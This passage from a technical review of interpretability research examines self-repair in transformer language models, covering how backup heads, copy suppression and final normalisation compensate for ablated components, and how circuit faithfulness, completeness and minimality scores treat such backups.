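Some of this variation may come from the method, since Rushing and Nanda describe a single replacement run, whereas McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit through the normalisation alone, even when the head's direct effect was positive.

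Self-repair is also hard to summarise as a percentage. On most tokens a head's direct effect is close to zero, so dividing by it can produce very large values. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 and later components change by 0.1 for some other reason, the head counts as 1,000% repaired. When Rushing and Nanda estimated the share due to the normalisation, they kept only the top 2% of tokens and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. This gave an average of about 30% of the direct effect in many layers. They warn that the same average could arise if the normalisation more than offset the head on 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

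### The name-movers and their backups

The source of the compensation can be examined more closely in the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues had already identified heads that respond when the name-movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this compensation in GPT-2 small by zero-ablating all three name-movers at once on four random sets of 96 prompts. The table gives each group of heads' contribution towards the right name minus its contribution towards the other name. The row for the rest of the model is the margin minus the heads' contributions.

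| Contribution to the margin | Intact | Name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup name-movers | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| rest of the model | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| **margin** | **2.574** | **2.290** | **−0.284** |

Together, the three name-movers have a direct effect of about 2.52 and a total effect of about 0.28, so compensation offsets 89% of the direct effect. The margin falls by 11%, compared with the 5% that Wang and colleagues found using mean ablation and a wider range of sentences.

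*Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes the small loss to the response of the eight backups, but by its own figures they account for only about half of the compensation. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads changed by slightly more, from opposing the right name to favouring it. This group includes the two negative name-movers, which Wang and colleagues also saw weaken after the removal, so reduced erasure probably explains part of the change. The calculation uses each run's own normalisation divisor, so if the ablation shrank the divisor, some of the increase comes from rescaling.

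Before the removal, the backups already contributed 0.57, more than a fifth of the intact margin, and this roughly tripled afterward. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes them as dormant, but they are closer to weak contributors that become stronger. In the two-component model, by contrast, $B$ writes nothing until $A$ is removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tests how much the margin depends on that increase, by holding the eight backups at their intact outputs after the name-movers are removed. The margin then falls by another 0.57, which matches the backups' intact contribution only by coincidence. Their direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so blocking the increase lowers the margin by only about half the amount expected from the direct effects. Presumably other components partly compensate for the frozen backups.

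The total effects of individual backups also grew. Removing one backup lowered the margin by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 after the name-movers were removed. These averages may hide large differences between heads. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments with resample ablation, the effect of removing three of the backups hardly changed.

### When later components get worse

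Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair is negative when the total effect is larger than the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by 0.8, its self-repair is −0.3. They call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head.

A negative value indicates breakage only if the head was helpful. Suppose a head directly contributes −0.5 to the logit, and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is again −0.3, but here the later components have offset part of the change, as they do when compensating for a helpful head.

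We would expect breakage from components that prepare information for others. The early layers of the Chinchilla model, for example, contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, but removing them does a lot of damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives another example from the IOI circuit, where removing the S-inhibition heads lowers the margin by 1.31 and removing the induction heads lowers it by 1.34. Removing the name-movers, which depend on both groups, lowers it by 0.28.

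The same ablation can cause both breakage and repair. Suppose the two-component model has a third component, $C$, that writes 0.8 times what $A$ writes. With $A = 3$, $C$ writes 2.4, the backup $B$ writes nothing and the output is 5.4. Removing $A$ reduces $C$ to zero and raises $B$ to 2.4, so the output falls to 2.4. The total effect is 3, equal to $A$'s direct effect, so measured self-repair is zero even though $B$ has replaced 80% of what $A$ wrote. Because this measure is the net of repair and breakage, a value near zero does not mean that the later components failed to respond.

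### Repair that direct effects do not capture

Rushing and Nanda consider their work strongly limited because it covers only the repair of direct effects. Some components matter because of what they supply to later ones, and other components may be able to supply the same thing. For example, a duplicate-token head might have no direct effect but add 2 units to the margin through later components. If it is removed and another duplicate-token head provides half of the signal, the margin falls by only 1. This is repair, but direct effect minus total effect is 0 − 1 = −1, which would count as breakage.

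McGrath and colleagues' method has the same limitation. They suggest that the later attention layer might replace both the lost contribution to the logit and features that other layers need, and they say that testing this would require several ablations at once.

It is therefore hard to know how widely repair extends beyond the heads that write the answer. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time, are not repaired, but they call their evidence anecdotal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead compares the total effects, in several models, of removing the five heads with the strongest induction pattern, removing the rest of the larger group they belong to, and removing the whole group. It reports the most extreme compensation in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. In four other models, removing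 the five heads alone does damage, and that damage plus the damage from removing the rest of the group is much greater than the damage from removing the whole group at once. One would expect this negative interaction if the heads depend on one another. Induction heads may therefore have backups in some models but not in others.

The findings are also limited to the outputs measured. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, measure one token's logit, and the IOI studies measure the difference between two tokens' logits. Later components could restore these values while the probabilities of other tokens changed considerably.

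### Newer models

More recent papers have found compensation in many other model families, but most address different questions, so they add little to the estimates of its size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measures repair in Pythia, OPT and Llama models as the gap between the measured output and the output expected if later components had not responded. However, the amount of direct contribution removed differed between models, so the gaps are not comparable.

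In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied individual MLP neurons and small parts of attention heads in Gemma, Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral models as the models judged factual claims. In 68 of 81 downstream directions, the response changed linearly with the strength of the intervention. This extends the evidence to more model families and smaller components, although Ahmad and colleagues argue that the responses are not a reaction to damage.

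*Conditional Co-Ablation* covers eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including versions of Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It tests on repeated random sequences whether the heads it identifies as backups help complete an induction circuit. These heads complete the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, and better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in five. The results suggest that backups are common, but do not measure the gap between direct and total effects.

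The newest large models have been studied for a different kind of recovery. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They damaged the prompt rather than the model, by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by inserting irrelevant sentences, and examined how the models still reached the right answer. They describe this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A model that still answers correctly when words are missing may be using the rest of the prompt, which does not require one component to take over from another.

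## Does compensation switch on after damage, or was it there already?

Removing a component shows how the model behaves with and without it, but not what happens in between. In the two-component model, $B$ writes nothing until $A$ falls below 2.4. Suppose we replace $B$ with an opponent that always writes −0.8 times what $A$ writes. The opponent writes −2.4 in the intact model and 0 once $A$ is gone, so its output rises by 2.4, the same as $B$'s. The two responses differ only when $A$ is partly reduced.

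| $A$ | $B$ writes | Change in $B$ | Opponent writes | Change in opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.92 | 0.48 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.96 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

$B$ has a threshold and switches on after damage, while the opponent follows the same rule before and after the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant parts that an ablation activates, like $B$. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation works like the opponent, and claim that this explains self-repair in general. Neither account fits all the mechanisms that researchers have proposed.

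### Heads that respond to an unfinished task

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible reason for backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and many layers each reduce the error in that guess. Several heads in different layers may therefore be able to do the same job. For copying a name, the steps would be:

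1. An early component writes a signal that a name needs copying.
2. The first head that can do this copies the name, and probably also writes a signal that the job is done.
3. Later heads with the same ability receive the second signal and do little.
4. If a researcher ablates the first head, the request remains but the "done" signal is missing, so a later head copies the name.

There is some evidence that the backup name-movers have the ability to copy names. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name-movers read, they began to copy names. On more varied text, backups sometimes copy names without any ablation. But giving them the earlier stream amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP between that point and the backups, so it does not show which of those components normally stops the backups from copying.

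Rushing and Nanda also tested whether a head's output acts as a signal that its job is done. They added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the same head reads, at one, three and five times its normal strength. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to the strength, which is consistent with such a signal. Other heads wrote more after receiving their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

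The hypothesis does not easily explain jobs that seem to have no backups. Rushing and Nanda mention induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token, and they doubt that a model could easily repeat something as complex as S-inhibition across layers. The hypothesis also does not predict the shape of the response. Head 21.1 responded in proportion, but a "done" signal could also work like a switch.

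*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds that the IOI backups respond more strongly with each additional name-mover removed. Gradual compensation could produce this pattern, but so can compensation with a threshold. If $A$ consisted of three name-movers that each wrote 1, removing them one at a time would make $B$ write 0.4, then 1.4, then 2.4.

The backups do not respond to damage in general. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets as the closest matches to the name-movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. Removing these sets did not make the known backups stand out from other heads.

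### Suppression that weakens

A model can compensate without another head taking over if a head that was already suppressing the answer suppresses it less. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name-movers in the IOI circuit. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. When the name-movers raise "Mary", head 10.7 suppresses it. Without the name-movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less and the margin recovers a little. Rushing and Nanda say this explains part of the backup behaviour in IOI.

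McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token they then found the neuron whose contribution had risen most. In the intact model, this neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit, and after the ablation it lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda call this weakening anti-erasure. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, so its total output would not have revealed the erasure.

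A few neurons can account for much of the response. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for a tenth of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that respond vary with the prompt. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

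Ranking neurons by how much they compensated exaggerates the role of the top ones, because other neurons change in the opposite direction. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in a final layer hardly change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel. The changes in the few strongest neurons could therefore add up to more than the layer's total response. These neurons also don't always suppress the correct token. In Llama-7B, only the single most responsive neuron did so on average.

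Copy suppression and anti-erasure both involve components that are active in the intact model, which makes them closer to the proportional opponent than to $B$. But an ablation measures them at only two points, which isn't enough to determine whether they weaken in proportion.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Part of the compensation needs no change in any head or neuron, because the divisor in the final normalisation, $S$, depends on the size of the whole stream. Components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the stream smaller. If $r$ is the stream and $h$ is the output of a zero-ablated head, the squared length of the stream changes from $|r|^2$ to

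$$|r-h|^2 = |r|^2 - 2\,r\cdot h + |h|^2,$$

which is smaller whenever $r\cdot h$ is more than half of $|h|^2$. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left.

Take again a head with nothing after it except the normalisation. Let $L$ be the correct token's logit, $d$ the head's direct effect and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. Subtracting Rushing and Nanda's formula for the loss from $d$ gives

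$$\text{repair} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)(L - d).$$

In the earlier example, this comes to 0.29 for a head with a direct effect of 0.5. The smaller divisor scales up all logits by the same factor, so it can widen any lead the correct token still has, but it cannot restore a lead that the ablation has reversed.

Rushing and Nanda checked how often the divisor shrinks when head 11.2 in Pythia-160M is ablated, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

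Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a sign that the normalisation does contribute to the repair, not as a precise measurement. The figure depends on how they selected and capped the data. It is also what remains after subtracting the changes in later heads and MLPs, so it includes the rescaling of those changes. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the figure as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 70% of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 43% of the repair.

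Rescaling explains less of the compensation in IOI. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its ablations with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value from the intact model, and the measured effect of the eight backup heads still grew about 80% as much. Most of their response therefore comes from changes in the heads themselves.

### Measuring the response at several doses

A researcher has to weaken a component gradually to see how the model's response changes with the amount of damage. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as the models judged factual claims true or false. They paired each true claim with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The margin was the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of words for the incorrect verdict.

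Ahmad and colleagues first searched the weights for neurons and small parts of attention heads that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". They call these components "directions" because each writes along a fixed vector. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the activation they had on the partner statement lowered the margin by 53% to 57%.

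They then varied the strength of the core's signal. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. At dose $\lambda$, the experimenter sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its intact value. A dose of 0 gives it the same value for both statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it normally has for the other statement.

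Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter does not choose them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $a(\lambda) = 3 + 2\lambda$. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −1.5, which moves the neuron further in the "false" direction than the false statement does. If the activations are 5 and 4, zero ablation is a dose of −9. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs.

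The next step is to measure what a later direction $r$ contributes at each dose:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ on the statement and record the margin.
2. Apply the same rule to the partner statement and record the activation of $r$ there.
3. Return to the first statement, keep the core at its dose, and give $r$ the activation it had on the partner.
4. Subtract the new margin from the first one.

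The result is $E_r(\lambda)$, the contribution of $r$ to the right verdict in a model whose core is at that dose. It is a total effect, because later components can respond to the change in $r$. Ahmad and colleagues propose that it follows a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

At a dose of 0, the core is the same on both statements, so $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes through other routes. (The fitted version allows a different value for true and false statements.) The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much $r$'s contribution depends on the core. As the core's signal weakens, a direction with a positive slope, called a relay, contributes less, while one with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes more.

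For example, neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral has an $\text{own}$ of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core carries no signal. It has almost no effect when the core has its partner's value.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio may differ elsewhere in the models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their connection to words about truth and falsity. For most directions, the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the researchers claim a linear response only within the natural range.

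Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in these responses when checked on one counterweight in each of three models. This does not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because they deleted components, which usually shrinks the stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations, which replaces one signal with another and can leave the stream just as large. They say that their check does not apply to deletions.

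### The same test on the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. They made the partner prompts by swapping the two names. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

| Head | Role | Slope | Fits the line |
|---|---|---|---|
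| 10.7 | negative name-mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name-mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name-mover | −0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

The copy-suppression head, 10.7, has by far the steepest slope. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, which behave most like the original name-movers, hardly respond. This agrees with what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the total effects of 10.1 and 10.10. Direct effects look different, since head 10.6 triples its direct contribution in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

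Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve in head 11.10's response to head 10.7. When they included 10.7 in the core, so that it could no longer respond freely, the curve became almost straight and the slope nearly quadrupled. Head 10.7 had been absorbing much of the signal from the name-movers. The shape of a response therefore depends on which other components are free to respond.

The term "counterweight" describes the slope, so a counterweight can still support the right answer in the intact model. For example, one direction in Mistral's head 22.20 contributes 0.22 to the right verdict when the core is intact and 0.30 when the core carries no signal. The IOI backups could follow such a line too, since as a group they already write towards the right name in the intact model.

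### Can these results rule out a threshold?

Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that many of the responding directions are already active before the damage. The clearest examples lower the margin in the intact model and lower it less as the core weakens. The evidence that the response is linear is weaker. The count of 68 shows only that the slopes are not zero, since the test did not check for linearity.

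A separate test did. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the response at ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of a direction's range. But $B$ would pass this test as well. Suppose $A$ writes $3\lambda$ towards the right verdict, so that $B$ writes $\max(0,\ 2.4 - 3\lambda)$:

| Dose $\lambda$ | 1 | ½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
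| $B$ writes | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| line fitted at 1, 0 and −1 | −0.1 | 1.25 | 2.6 | 3.95 | 5.3 |

The line misses by at most 0.35 at the two new doses, which is 6.5% of $B$'s range. $B$ is silent until the dose falls to 0.8, but the highest dose tested below 1 is ½. (Swapping in $B$'s value from the partner statement would double its figures without changing their shape.)

The results do count against a much later threshold. In another test, Ahmad and colleagues predicted the response at a dose of 0 from the other four doses, with a median error of 9%. If a component did not respond until the dose reached 0 and its response then rose steadily, the error would be 38%.

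The paper acknowledges that its tests do not favour a line over other smooth curves. A quadratic curve predicted the responses at ½ and −½ about six times better than a line, measured by squared error relative to the measurement noise. The paper argues that the curvature is small and that adding a squared term barely changes the slope. The second point is weak because a squared term has little influence on the estimated slope when the doses are symmetrical around zero, whatever the true shape is.

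Averaging can also hide thresholds. The fits use averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements in each model. Suppose a component switches on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair. If these doses are spread evenly between 1 and −1, the average response is a straight line.

Ahmad and colleagues give another argument that the coupling exists before any ablation. Directions whose input weights lined up better with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports a fixed connection between the core and these directions, but $B$ would also need a fixed connection to $A$ if it switched on only in $A$'s absence. The weights show that a component can receive the signal, but the threshold depends on what the component does with it.

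Testing many doses just below 1 on individual prompts would give stronger evidence. A threshold backup would not respond to the first small reductions, while a proportional opponent would respond immediately. An experimenter could also strengthen the core. If $A$ rose from 3 to 4, $B$ would still write nothing, but the opponent's output would go from −2.4 to −3.2.

Even a clear result on the true/false task would not settle other cases. Ahmad and colleagues measure the model's answer at a single token, and they list longer generated text as an open question. Their IOI experiment adds a second task, but it also measures one answer at one position.

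### Why training might produce compensation

McGrath and colleagues reject dropout as the explanation for backups, since their model was trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers. It is then unclear why backups form, because nobody ablates the model's layers in normal use, and spare capacity for that event seems to waste parameters. They suggest that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour models that can work without it. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

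Components that already opposed the prediction before the ablation would not need such an explanation. A component that tones down overconfident predictions could be useful on every prompt, and it would compensate for an ablation because there was less to tone down. Rushing and Nanda likewise warn that self-repair may be a by-product of other mechanisms, as it is with the normalisation. This account works less well for the IOI backup heads that write the answer themselves, although under the iterative inference hypothesis those heads are also useful on other text.

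### What a small perturbation can detect

Whether an experimenter can find compensation without removing anything depends on how the second component responds to small changes. Suppose we lower $A$ from 3 to 2.9. With $B$ as the second component, the output falls by the full 0.1, just as it would with no backup. With the proportional opponent, the output falls by only 0.02, because the opponent writes 0.08 less against $A$. Both compensate by 2.4 when $A$ is removed, but only the opponent's compensation can be detected from a small change like this one.

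## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality reward when there is a backup?

Anyone who draws a circuit for the two-component model must decide whether to include $B$, which writes nothing until $A$ is removed. Wang and colleagues faced the same decision over the backup name-movers in GPT-2 small, and included all eight in their IOI circuit. They then tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, three criteria that treat backups differently.

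### The three criteria

All three criteria compare average margins. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ a circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablate every attention head outside it and leave the MLPs running. $F(C)$ is the average margin in this condition, and $F(M)$ is the average margin of the intact model. If $K$ is a set of components from the circuit, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without them and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. The criteria use these quantities:

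$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{faithfulness gap} &= |F(M) - F(C)|\\
\text{completeness gap for } K &= |F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|\\
\text{minimality score of } v \text{ given } K &= |F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|
\end{aligned}
$$

A circuit is faithful if its faithfulness gap is small. It is complete if its completeness gap is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. When $K$ is empty, the two gaps are equal, so every complete circuit is also faithful. A circuit is minimal if each component $v$ has a large minimality score for at least one set $K$ of other components.

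Wang and colleagues explain the need for $K$ with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The chains run in parallel, and either one is enough for the model to give the right answer. A circuit containing only $C_1$ is faithful. But if $C_1$ is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty, while the model still answers correctly using $C_2$. A complete circuit therefore has to include both chains.

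Minimality needs $K$ for a related reason. If the circuit includes both chains, removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing, because $C_2$ still produces the answer. But if we first remove $C_2$ as the set $K$, removing that component destroys the answer. Without this step, every component of the circuit would look unnecessary.

### The criteria in the two-component model

The two-component model has a margin of 3 when intact, 3 with only $A$, 2.4 with only $B$ and 0 with neither. All its scores follow from these four margins.

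| Circuit | $F(C)$ | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality score of $A$ | Minimality score of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{A\}$ | 3 | 0 | 2.4 ($K = \{A\}$) | 3 | |
| $\{B\}$ | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 ($K = \{B\}$) | | 2.4 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6, or 3 without $B$ | 0, or 2.4 without $A$ |

Faithfulness can give $B$ too little credit or too much, depending on whether $A$ is in the circuit. If it is, adding $B$ makes no difference, since $\{A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ both reach 100% of the intact margin. If $A$ is not in the circuit, $B$ reaches 80% by itself, although its direct and total effects in the intact model are both zero. Running $\{B\}$ alone requires ablating $A$, which makes $B$ write, so the score measures $B$ in a damaged model.

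The same test gives $A$ too little credit when $B$ is already in the circuit. Adding $A$ to $\{B\}$ raises the score from 80% to 100%, so $A$ seems to contribute only a fifth of the margin, even though $A$ writes the whole margin in the intact model.

The minimality score depends just as much on the choice of $K$. If $K$ is empty, $A$ scores 0.6 and $B$ scores 0, which are their total effects. A researcher who tried only an empty $K$ would discard $B$ and think $A$ unimportant. Removing $B$ first raises the score of $A$ to 3, its direct effect. Removing $A$ first raises the score of $B$ to 2.4, so $B$ passes minimality because of something it does only when $A$ is absent.

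Completeness does not score components individually, but it is the only criterion that $\{A\}$ fails. Only $\{A, B\}$ passes the completeness test, and here that is the whole model. The whole model always passes, because the two terms in its completeness gap are the same. Completeness is therefore informative only when there is some limit on what the circuit may include.

### Why completeness exposes repair

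Completeness compares what the same removal does to the circuit and to the model. Write $T_C(K)$ for the loss when a researcher removes $K$ from the circuit, and $T_M(K)$ for the loss when the researcher removes it from the model. Both are total effects. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$F(M\setminus K) - F(C\setminus K) = \big[F(M) - F(C)\big] + \big[T_C(K) - T_M(K)\big].$$

For a perfectly faithful circuit the first bracket is zero, so the completeness gap is the difference between the damage to the circuit and the damage to the model. Removing $A$ damages the circuit $\{A\}$ by 3 and the model by 0.6, so the gap is 2.4. This equals the compensatory effect, because the circuit leaves out the only component that could compensate. A circuit that included some of the backups would also recover part of the loss, and its gap would be smaller.

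A researcher can detect an omitted eraser from the faithfulness score, but not an omitted backup that is silent in the intact model. The intact model with the eraser $E$ has a margin of 0.9, while the circuit $\{A\}$ has a margin of 3, so the circuit is clearly unfaithful. Removing $A$ from both lowers both margins to 0, leaving no gap.

### How the IOI circuit scored

The full IOI circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it reaches 87% of the intact margin of 3.56. Wang and colleagues compared it with a 13-head circuit they call naive, which leaves out the backups, the negative name-movers and three of the heads that help detect the repeated name. The naive circuit has a gap of only 0.1, about 3% of the intact margin, so it is the better circuit when judged by faithfulness alone.

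The naive circuit probably owes part of this score to errors that cancel. Leaving out the negative name-movers raises the margin, while leaving out the backups and the weaker detection heads lowers it. The appendix of the paper gives an idea of the amounts. Removing both negative name-movers from the full circuit raises its margin from 2.62 to 4.07. (The 2.62 does not match the 3.10 that the main text implies for the full circuit, so the appendix is more useful for comparing heads than for exact values.)

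To look for completeness gaps, Wang and colleagues chose $K$ in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets of the circuit at random.
- They removed one class of heads at a time, such as all the name-movers.
- They built up sets step by step with a greedy search. At each step they drew ten of the remaining heads at random (five for the naive circuit), added the one with the largest effect to $K$, and continued. They ran the search ten times and kept the five worst sets.

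Removing random sets or whole classes of heads left the full circuit and the model with similar margins. The naive circuit failed both tests, because the model did much better than the circuit after the same heads were removed. Adding the backups and the other heads that the naive circuit omits therefore made the circuit respond more like the model, but worsened its faithfulness score.

The greedy search found much larger gaps in the full circuit, up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin. The naive circuit's gaps were about as large. One of the sets contained two name-movers, two induction heads and a head that copies information from the previous token. Others combined negative name-movers with heads from earlier steps of the task. Because the sets mixed heads from different classes, Wang and colleagues could not tell what the circuit was missing. They describe the search as maximising the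 completeness gap, but their pseudocode picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own margin. If they ran the search as the pseudocode describes, there may be sets with even larger gaps.

### The backups' minimality scores

Every head in the full circuit passed minimality, with a score of at least 1% of the intact margin. To score the backups, Wang and colleagues removed the three name-movers and then most of the backups one after another, so each backup's score comes from a more heavily damaged circuit than the last. The table lists these heads in order of removal, and each row starts from the margin left by the row above.

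| Head removed | Role | Margin before | Margin after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name-mover | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 | name-mover | 2.26 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 | name-mover | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| 10.10 | backup | 2.11 | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| 10.6 | backup | 1.88 | 1.65 | −0.23 |
| 10.2 | backup | 1.65 | 1.49 | −0.16 |
| 10.1 | backup | 1.49 | 1.37 | −0.12 |
| 11.2 | backup | 1.37 | 0.95 | −0.42 |
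| 9.7 | backup | 0.95 | 0.81 | −0.14 |

Backup 11.2 scores higher than any of the three name-movers. This resembles the two-component model, where $B$ scores 2.4 without $A$, but $A$ scores only 0.6 while $B$ is present. Wang and colleagues tested the name-movers with all eight backups still in place, so the backups could make up for part of each loss. They tested 11.2 after removing the name-movers and four other backups. The definition would also allow testing 9.9 in a circuit without backups, which might well give it a larger score.

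Head 9.6 passes the minimality test even though removing it improves the margin, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found. The minimality score is an absolute value, so a head counts as necessary whether removing it hurts or helps. Passing therefore shows that a head affects the circuit's output in some condition, but not that it helps.

The two remaining backups, 9.0 and 11.9, have the lowest scores in the circuit. With the name-movers and negative name-movers gone, removing either backup lowers the margin from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1.1% of the intact margin. Duplicate-token head 0.1 has the highest score. With the other two duplicate-token heads gone, removing it lowers the margin from 1.90 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups using a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and they note that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

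### Why nobody checks every set

A circuit of $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit therefore give 67,108,864 possible choices of $K$. Each choice requires computing two average margins, one for the circuit and one for the model. At one second per choice, the full test would take just over two years. A circuit of 200 neurons has about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ subsets.

Sampling does not solve this problem, because completeness is a claim about every $K$. A sample can refute it by including one bad set, but cannot prove it. Minimality is easier to establish, since each component needs only one suitable $K$.

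Random sets are also poorly suited to finding backups. Each head has an even chance of being in the set, so removing a random $K$ removes about half of the circuit, usually including several heads that supply the backups with information. The IOI circuit has 13 heads in the steps before the name-movers, and only one random set in 65,536 contains all three name-movers and none of those 13. Removing a whole class at a time tests for repair more directly, but the researcher must already know the classes.

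### Normalised faithfulness and completeness

Many later papers use a simpler pair of scores. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, expressed faithfulness as a share of the model's performance, after subtracting what remains when every component is ablated. They measured completeness by running the same test on everything outside the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, state both scores as

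$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{faithfulness} &= \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}\\[4pt]
\text{completeness} &= \frac{m(M\setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $m$ is the average of the chosen measure, such as the margin, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with all components ablated. The baseline matters because a mean-ablated model may still have a preference between the two answers. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name is confusing, since a lower completeness score indicates a more complete circuit.

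This completeness score covers only one of the sets that Wang and colleagues' criterion requires. If $K$ is the whole circuit, then $C \setminus K$ is empty and their gap becomes $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$. Dividing this by $F(M) - F(\varnothing)$ gives the normalised score, apart from the sign. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly remove the entire circuit and measure how far performance falls. They cite earlier work that recommended this test because sampling too few sets can give unreliable results.

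In the two-component model, the simpler test is good enough:

| Circuit | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $\{A\}$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0.8 | 1 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 1 | 0 |

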